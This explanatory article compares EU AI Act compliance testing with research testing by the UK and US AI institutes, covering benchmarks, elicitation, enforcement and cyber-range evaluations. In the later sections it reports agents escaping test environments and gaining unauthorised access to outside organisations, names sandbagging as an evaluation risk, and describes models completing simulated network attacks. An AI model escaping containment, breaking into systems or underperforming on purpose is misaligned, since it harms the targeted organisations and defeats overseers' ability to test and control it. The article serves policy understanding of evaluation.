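# Testing AI models for legal compliance and testing them for research: how government AI institutes differ

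## What the two kinds of evaluation are and who carries them out

Model evaluation is the structured testing of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can get it to do. The companies that build advanced models test them before release, and since 2023 several governments have set up bodies that test them too. The British and American bodies test mainly to learn what the models can do and what risks follow. The European Union also uses the results to check legal compliance. Its AI Act places duties on companies that offer advanced models in the EU, and a regulator, the AI Office, needs evidence of whether each company has met them.

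### A small example, and the main kinds of test

Suppose a group of virologists writes 200 multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, such as why a cell culture died or which step of a procedure to repeat. An evaluator puts each question to a model, compares its answers with the virologists' key and finds that 140 are right, a score of 70%. This is a small but complete evaluation. It matters for safety because knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher rescue an experiment could also help someone make a weapon. Specialists call such knowledge "dual-use".

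A test like this one, with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, is called a benchmark. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a real one called DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with the US government's testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions, which experts selected and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. The models also answered most of the questions they had flagged as possibly dual-use, so the results gave information about their tendencies as well as their knowledge. Scale kept the questions secret because models can learn a widely distributed test in training and then score well because they have seen it before. A test kept secret like this is called a held-out test.

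In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The attacks may be automated or carried out by skilled people, and they may target a whole product or a single safeguard.

A human uplift study measures people. One group attempts a task with the model's help, another attempts it without, and the difference between them is the uplift, meaning the help that the model gives beyond what a person already knows. Scale's research lead described DualChem as a way to study the uplift a novice could get, but a set of questions records only the model's answers. Finding out whether a novice could act on those answers takes a trial with novices. Guidance on such trials is still in draft at the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites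 comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government now uses in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).)

Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's full ability in any of these tests. The model that answered 140 virology questions correctly might answer 165 with better instructions, a search tool and more computing time, so an evaluator who never tried these would report too low a figure. Safeguards can also lower the score, because a model gets no mark for a question it refuses, even if it could have answered. For this reason, developers frequently give the US centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

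### One score, two uses

People use the results of a research-oriented evaluation to learn about a model or a risk, with no legal finding attached. They use the results of a compliance evaluation to decide whether a company has met a legal duty. Because the difference lies in how people use the results, a reader couldn't tell from the 200 virology questions which kind of evaluation they belonged to.

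A research institute that obtained the 70% score might compare it with an earlier model's 45% to see how fast the ability is growing. It might also rerun the test with better tools, warn ministers, or advise the developer to strengthen its safeguards on virology. If somebody later found ten wrong entries in the answer key, the institute would correct the score and continue its work.

A regulator uses the same score differently. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to such models. It sets no pass mark in biology, and a high score is not in itself an offence. Suppose a company has promised in its safety plan to add safeguards for any model that scores above 65% on the virology test. If the company reports 70%, the regulator has to ask whether the safeguards are in place and good enough. If it reports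 60% and the regulator's own testers get 70%, the regulator must ask whether the company tested properly. Ten wrong entries in the answer key matter a great deal here, because correcting them could lower a score of 70% to 65%, which is not above the threshold. A company facing a fine would have every reason to look for them.

An evaluation can also change from one kind to the other. A research institute's score becomes compliance evidence when a company cites it to the regulator, although the test's designers may not have intended that use. Advice from INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation, is consistent with this distinction. According to the summary in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), INESIA advises that evaluators short of time or money should first establish what decision the work will inform,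 for whom, and which results would change the next step.

### The three government bodies

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and not a separate agency. A Commission decision (European Commission, 2024) placed it in the directorate-general for communications networks and technology. It supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to use the office to demand documents from companies, evaluate their models and impose fines. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office is small for a regulator of this industry. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to a Commission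 vice-president quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation within a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", that its evaluations will not designate any system as safe, and that it will not be responsible for release decisions. It tests leading models before and after launch, and gets access to unreleased ones by collaborating with the companies. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

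The American body, part of NIST in the Department of Commerce, began as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by late October 2026. Evaluations it published before the latest change carry the older initials. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

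CAISI is less firmly established than the other two. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to give the centre, which had no statute of its own, a basis in law. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. The story also cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office.

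Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a company to do anything. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a policy brief on the early British, American and Japanese institutes, lists their lack of regulatory powers as a shared feature. "Research-oriented" fits CAISI more loosely than UK AISI, because CAISI's tasks include assessing the state of international competition in AI and guarding American technology against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. CAISI's evaluations count as research-oriented because they don't lead to legal findings, even though they are not free of national interest.

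### Who does the testing under EU law

In a compliance evaluation under the AI Act, the provider does most of the testing, and the AI Office checks its work. The provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market.

Much of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), which independent experts drafted at the Commission's invitation. The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a provider a recognised way to show that it is meeting its duties under the Act. Providers that don't sign must show this by other means. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk.

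Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* sets out what that chapter requires of signatories. Before releasing a model, a signatory must write a safety framework that includes the categories of risk, the events that trigger an evaluation, and the measures that will reduce each risk. It must then identify the risks its model poses and analyse them through rigorous evaluation. It reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. The office can ask for more information, and if the documents leave questions unresolved, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

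Compliance evaluation covers both the tests a provider runs to show that it has met its duties and any tests the regulator runs to check. The provider has better access to the model and knows it best, but it also has an interest in the result. Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose that they made these choices. If that is right, a regulator could receive every document it asked for and still not know why a company considered, say, twenty hours of red-teaming enough.

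### What makes a result trustworthy

Arguments about both kinds of evaluation depend on four qualities of a measurement. A car's fuel consumption helps to tell them apart. A garage puts a car on rollers, runs the engine through a set programme and records 5 litres per 100 kilometres.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the conditions of the test. A leaking fuel line would undermine it, because the garage would count leaked petrol as fuel the car had burned. External validity means that the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. Even if the garage measures accurately, the car may use more fuel on a mountain road in winter than the test showed. Repeatability means that the same garage gets the same figure when it runs the same car through the same programme again. Reproducibility means that a second garage gets a consistent figure under the same programme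 and conditions. Repeatability and reproducibility do not guarantee either kind of validity. If every garage uses a meter that reads 10% low, their figures will be consistent but wrong.

In the virology test, internal validity fails if the answer key has mistakes or if the questions were in the model's training data. External validity is harder to achieve, because choosing the right answer from a list is very different from helping a person at a laboratory bench. Repeatability is also a problem, since a language model's answers usually depend partly on chance, and it may get 140 questions right on Monday and 136 on Tuesday. For reproducibility, a second team needs the questions, the exact instructions to the model, its settings and the scoring rules.

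ExecutiveGov reports that NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. On the 200 virology questions, the model's accuracy is exactly 70%, but its wider accuracy has to be estimated. If the 200 are a random sample of the questions that virologists might have asked, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the wider accuracy is therefore roughly 64% to 76%, which includes the imagined company's 65% line. A larger test would narrow this range, but written questions cannot show what happens in the laboratory.

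Evaluators have not yet agreed on how to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on draft guidance until March 2026, describes consistent practices for doing so as "only beginning to emerge".

### The International Network

Governments are trying to develop such practices together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it took its new name at a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and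 Britain's new role as coordinator on 9 December.

The Network has no authority over companies or its own members. Its members exchange methods and have run some tests jointly. In 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, the Network completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test companies' models. The guidance covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, keep results comparable, improve elicitation step by step, and keep records.

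The EU is a legislator, and its regulator can fine a company over a badly tested model. The British institute declines to call any model safe, and the American centre works by agreement. All three can use the same benchmark, but it is less clear that they can use the same method, which covers the choice of test, the effort spent on elicitation, the proof required and who gets to see it. A test that is good for learning about a model may be poor evidence of whether its maker has kept the law.

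## The case for testing to establish compliance

A law that requires companies to assess the risks of their models achieves little if nobody can check whether they have done so. The EU's AI Office has to be able to check whether companies meet each duty, hold competing companies to the same duty, and defend its conclusions in court. The EU's rules therefore specify in detail how a company should test, what it should record, and when the office may intervene.

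### What a regulator needs from a test

Suppose a law required companies only to test their models "properly". One company could ask its model 20 virology questions, another could run laboratory trials with novices, and both could say they had complied. The regulator would have no firm basis for telling the first company it had done too little.

The Code describes what a good evaluation includes, and it also requires each company to commit in advance to thresholds that others can check. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), by one of the Code's drafters, reproduces the full text, which consists of broad commitments and numbered "measures" for carrying them out. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory sets measurable tiers for each main risk, defined by what the model can do. The promise in the virology example, to add safeguards to any model that scores above 65%, would be a tier of this kind. It gives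 the regulator a threshold to check, although the company chose that threshold itself.

Equal treatment matters because careful testing takes weeks and costs money. A company that does it may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner, unless the rival has the same duty. The rules still allow some differences in treatment. Since each company sets its own tiers, one may have to add safeguards at a score of 70% while another may be free to release a model with the same score. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute. Christoph notes that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information than signatories, because the Commission has said it will trust signatories more.

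A finding must also hold up if the provider challenges it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure for cases that may end in a fine. The Commission sends its preliminary findings to the provider, which can ask to see the file and has at least 21 days to reply in writing and submit evidence. If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a formal decision, but it can reopen the case if that decision relied on misleading information or if the model's risks change significantly. A provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

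This procedure affects how a regulator has to test. Suppose a model scores 70% in the office's tests on the virology questions where the company reported 60%. The company's lawyers will ask whether the testers used the same version of the model, whether they gave it a search tool that ordinary users lack, and how they marked ambiguous answers. A research institute could work through these questions with the company over a few weeks. The office needs the answers on record before it sends its findings, because the company will challenge anything left undocumented.

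### What the law asks of providers

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, as part of this evaluation. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. Because evaluation is itself a legal duty, a provider that released a model without evaluating it would break the law even if the model were harmless.

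The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the duties for such models. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces alongside the Code, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to reserve the duties for the most advanced ones.

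Article 55 leaves open how good an evaluation has to be, and the Code supplies most of the answer. Before a signatory puts a model on the EU market, Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment, which ends with a decision on whether each systemic risk is acceptable. If one is not, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
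- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Measure 3.2 sets requirements for the evaluations used in this assessment. The evaluations must be at least state-of-the-art, which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond the best practice that providers already accept. A company therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one. The Code lists suitable methods, including question sets, red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations, and leaves the company to choose those that fit the model and the risk.

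Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour without a fixed list of tasks. A company that ran only fixed tests would miss any danger that the tests' designers had not thought of. Open-ended testing seems to fit badly with a legal check, since nobody can say in advance what would count as a pass, but the regulator can still check that the testing took place, who did it, how long they spent and what they found.

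### The quality standard in Appendix 3

Appendix 3 of the Code states how good the evaluations in a full assessment must be. It requires scientific and technical rigour, which it breaks down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary suggests ways to show each of them:

| Quality | What a company might do to show it |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | Use a large enough sample, keep test questions out of the training data, and run the test several times under different conditions |
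| External validity | Document how the test environment differs from the real world |
| Reproducibility | Have an independent team repeat the test, or give the AI Office the data, code and methods to do so |

Repeated runs count towards internal validity, but repeatability is not a separate requirement. The suggestions give a regulator specific questions to ask. In the virology example, the office could ask why the company thought 200 questions were enough when the margin of error included the company's own 65% threshold.

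The appendix also sets a minimum for elicitation. The company must at least match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario it is worried about, and it must give the model the tools it would have in normal use. If the scenario involves a small group with some laboratory training and a modest budget, asking the model plain questions without tools would fall short, because the group could do better than that. The company's testers would have to try skilful instructions, a search tool and more computing time, as well as retraining the model if the group could plausibly do so. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

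This minimum lets a regulator make a specific criticism that the company can answer: that its testers did less than the attacker it described could do. Saying only that the company could have tried harder proves nothing against it, because researchers can always try one more set of instructions in any elicitation test. The two sides may still disagree about how skilled the attacker would be.

Evaluation teams must have suitable expertise, and the Code's indicators of this include a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. They need enough computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. They also need engineers who can find the software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time to design, debug, run and analyse an evaluation for most risks and methods.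 This is not a fixed minimum, but if a company considered twenty hours of red-teaming enough, the office could ask why its model needed so much less time than usual.

The Code requires independent external evaluators, who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, to evaluate the model in addition to the company's own tests. A company may do without them in two cases. The first is when its model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already met the Code's conditions. The second is when it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives a company that wants to avoid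 outsiders little reason to search hard, so the office has to look closely at any claim that a search failed.

Many tests during a model's development do not have to meet this standard. Under Measure 1.2, companies are to run lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated benchmarks, at chosen points in a model's life, and these evaluations are exempt from Appendix 3. A company might run one whenever it has doubled the computing power spent on training, or before it gives the model new tools. The exemption makes frequent testing practical. A company should follow up a surprising result with a deeper assessment, but a good result on a quick test cannot replace the full assessment before release.

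### What goes into the Model Report

The Model Report normally reaches the office by the time the provider puts the model on the market. Measure 7.3 requires it to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. Along with a score, such as 60% in virology, the provider must describe the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation, and compare the score with human performance where such figures exist. It must also compare the risks when safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have brought out the model's full abilities, and describe the access and resources that its own testers and the external evaluators had.

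It must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A small calculation gives an idea of how much five samples can reveal. Suppose the company marked ten of the 200 virology answers wrongly, and a reviewer at the office would recognise any such mistake on seeing it. The probability that five random samples include at least one of the ten is

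1 − (190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197 × 186/196) ≈ 0.23.

The reviewer would therefore miss the problem about three times in four. With 50 samples, the reviewer would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. The office can ask for more samples, and would need to before relying on a result that mattered to a case.

The Code partly answers Martino Lena's objection that nobody requires companies to disclose how they decided a test was conclusive. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, and their reasons for choosing particular methods, so that they can give this information to the office on request. They don't have to volunteer it, so the office has to know what to ask for. The Code also states that adherence to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

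### How the office checks

The office usually starts with technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss how the provider assesses and reduces risks and clarify what the Act requires. They have held these dialogues since the duties took effect in August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls them "a first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

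Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that the Act requires, Model Reports and other material needed to assess compliance. A company that doesn't answer, or that gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine for that alone.

Article 92 allows the office to evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 92*, permits this on two grounds:

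- **To assess compliance**, where the information that the Commission gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- **To investigate systemic risks at EU level**, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel, which advises the office.

The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. On either ground, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it can demand access to the model. A refusal can lead to a fine. The systemic-risk ground does not depend on gaps in a company's documents, so a provider with perfect paperwork could still face a test.

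Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a risk. In the most extreme case, it can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can order risk reduction where an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, which gives the office's own testing a legal role that a company's documents can't fill. Providers can also offer commitments. Christoph explains that the Commission may make these binding and close the matter, as it often does in competition cases.

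Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For providers with a turnover of €500 million or less, the cap is €15 million.

### Why the office's own test comes late

The office begins its supervision of AI models with meetings and letters partly because the Act places the duty to evaluate on the provider. The office usually has to decide whether the company assessed its model properly, and most of the evidence for that is in the company's records. If a Model Report names no external evaluator and gives no valid reason for the omission, the office can establish the failure by reading the report, and running its own virology test would add no further evidence of it.

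The law also requires the office to justify each more intrusive step. Before it can evaluate a model for compliance, the office must have found the information obtained under Article 91 insufficient. Its request for access must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. If the office skips these steps, the company could challenge the test, and the office might be unable to use the result even if it is accurate.

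It is also practical for the office's testers to read the company's documents first. These describe which versions of the model exist, how the company's testers elicited their results and where they were uncertain, so the office's testers can concentrate on the doubtful results. The office's small staff could not repeat every company's evaluations.

The disadvantage is delay. The Act does not require the office to approve a model before release, and the Code lets a company acting in good faith send its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version. By the time the office has requested documents, found them insufficient and arranged access, the public may have used the model for months and the company may have released a newer one.

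The European Commission can act sooner. It can test a model on grounds of systemic risk, and its implementing regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that, at first sight, points to an infringement.

### What has happened since August 2026

Before its powers began, the Commission depended on companies' willingness to give access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* made this point when OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new GPT-5.5 Cyber model. Anthropic was then under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities had caused concern. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported a Commission spokesman's statement that once the powers started, the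 Commission would make sure it received access "if needed".

The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* records that the detailed rules on evaluations and proceedings took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. Mätzler reports that the first formal requests for information followed on 24 August, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

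Some providers received no requests from the Commission. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some developers. In October, she said that the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

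Two incidents from the summer have become the main test of the system. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public. An official said at the time that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

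It did follow up, in the order the Act suggests. Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

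In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

No Article 92 evaluation appears to be publicly known as of early December 2026, though the office could have started one without announcing it. An open letter that Uuk summarises in the same newsletter called for evaluations to follow the information requests, which suggests that its signatories knew of none.

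The incidents have also raised doubts about what the duty covers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Code does commit signatories to assessing risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act. If the lawyers are right, the office could have excellent evidence that a company failed to contain its model and still be unable to find a breach. A research institute could study the same escape without settling whether the Act applies.

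### Does the office check models or paperwork?

Critics argue that this system checks paperwork more than it checks models. The signatories of the open letter, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. Christoph warned in May that enforcement might produce documents that satisfy a legal requirement but contain no useful safety information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

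The objection is most convincing for mistakes that leave no trace in the documents. Suppose a company's testers work honestly for four weeks but never find the instructions that would raise the model's virology score from 60% to 70%. Their Model Report describes the method accurately and the samples are genuine. A reviewer could read every page and find nothing wrong, because only a better test would show that the model can score higher.

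Defenders of the system can reply that much of this paperwork is evidence from tests on models, including the models' actual outputs. External evaluators provide a second set of results in most full assessments, and a company that misleads the office risks a fine. Tax authorities similarly read everyone's returns and audit only a few, but the possibility of an audit gives everyone a reason to be accurate.

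Documents can also reveal failures that a model's test scores would not, such as a company having no plan for a model that crosses its threshold, or managers ignoring their own evaluators. According to Constantin, one topic in the first requests was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. To answer that, the office has to examine the companies' practices and systems as well as their models.

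This reply works well against the claim that documents are useless, but it is weaker against honest underestimates. The threat of a fine can make a company try harder, but it doesn't reveal what the company's testers have missed. The office depends on external evaluators and its own tests to find those mistakes. The comparison with tax also assumes that some audits take place. If the office never evaluates a model, companies will learn to prepare documents that satisfy a reader, and will have less reason to worry about what other testers might find.

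## The case for testing to learn

An honest company can miss a danger because nobody has worked out how to test for it, and a regulator that uses the same tests will miss it too. The British and American institutes spend much of their effort on this problem. The first argument for leaving them free of legal duties is that testers are still finding out which methods work. Some risks also appear before anyone has listed them. Testers who aren't building a legal case can change their methods as they go, and companies may be more willing to help them.

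### Too early for certificates

The UK government founded UK AISI to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. That mission is hard to turn into a checklist, because the abilities most likely to surprise a government are those nobody thought to test.

AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes safety testing as "a nascent science, with virtually no established standards of best practice". The institute therefore did not guarantee that its feedback to companies was accurate, and called itself a "secondary check". It hoped to provide early warning. In one study, its researchers tested models from 2021 to 2023 on 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. A rise of that size in two years was a good reason to expect much more capable models soon, although nobody could judge from a score of 60% whether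 a particular model was safe.

Drawing on its first year of testing, AISI judged in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was "too nascent" for an outside evaluation to serve as a certificate of safety. One reason for doubt is the difficulty of elicitation, which means finding the most that a determined user could get out of a model. The institute's testers rewrote instructions, adjusted settings, gave models extra training, broke safeguards and attached software tools, but they still had "a long way to go" before they could claim to have done this. A low score may therefore mean that the model is harmless or that the testers didn't try the right thing.

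The institute also described a pilot scheme in which early results determine how much testing to do. Automated tests come first and take a few days. If they show a worrying jump over earlier models, staff spend another week or two on tailored elicitation, new attacks and some expert red-teaming. The most serious findings lead to several weeks of work, which can include human uplift studies. The institute acknowledged that it didn't yet know how often the quick tests miss something that the slower ones would find.

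### What a tester gains by not building a case

A tester halfway through the 200 virology questions might notice that the model does much better when it can keep notes in a file. A research institute can provide the file and start again. It can also replace ten ambiguous questions with harder ones. The AI Office could do the same, but if it had tested a rival company's model last month without the file, it would have to explain why the two companies faced different tests. It would also have to explain any further improvements.

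Research testers can also follow a lead that fits no category. According to AISI, its red-teamers sometimes start from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and explore how far a model can get. They usually try each scenario only once, so they can find something unexpected but can't reliably estimate how often it happens. The Code requires open-ended testing too, but each company arranges the testing for its own model. An institute that finds something odd in one company's model can look for it in other companies' models.

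The argument that companies cooperate more with institutes that can't fine them is harder to prove. UK AISI and CAISI cannot compel companies to cooperate, yet companies have given them unreleased models and switched off safeguards for them. A company has less to fear from showing a problem to a body that can't fine it, and it gets expert testing in return. But AI companies have many other reasons to stay on good terms with the British and American governments, so their cooperation is only weak evidence that they share because there are no fines.

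### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI tested how well it could carry out cyberattacks, and in particular whether it could link many steps into a complete attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two types of task.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag", which makes scoring simple. No model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

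Each of these tasks tests a single skill, whereas a real attack can take dozens of steps across many machines. To test models on longer attacks, UK AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its range The Last Ones imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

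Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. To draw out its abilities, the testers explicitly told it to attack and gave it access to the network. It completed the whole attack in three attempts, which no model had done before, and finished 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's results were still improving as it approached the 100 million limit, so UK AISI expected that it would have scored higher with more tokens.

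AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack a small, weakly defended company network once someone had given it access. The range had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network. The model also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

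### How the testing changed afterwards

UK AISI soon had reason to revise these results, after Anthropic gave it a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself. If the two versions were equally capable and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded overall, the newer version would get six or more of those nine by chance about 18% of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is stronger evidence because no model had completed that range before. Anyone who took the April failure as a sign of safety would have been wrong within weeks about a model with the same name.

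The institute had also concluded in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show which of the best models was stronger. It spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The Last Ones contains a weak route that its designers planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the new range has stronger security and no planted route.

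The models began with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to take control of the Windows machines in its research section. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

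The institute's testers also saw behaviour they had not seen in earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. A test that recorded only whether a model reached its goal would have missed this behaviour, which matters because a model that can invent a method is dangerous to more networks than one that only reuses known attacks.

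Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out the many limits that UK AISI attached to the result:

- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so ordinary users would not get the same performance.
- The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responding to the attack.
- One standard Windows security feature was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
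- The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.
- A badly configured router let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and skip machines that they should have had to break into first.

The router fault shows how testing for research differs from testing for compliance. UK AISI could publish its result along with the fault, and readers could allow for it. If the AI Office had relied on the same runs to accuse OpenAI of underestimating its model, the company's lawyers could have argued that the test was easier than the office had intended. The office would probably have had to fix the router and repeat the runs before sending its findings.

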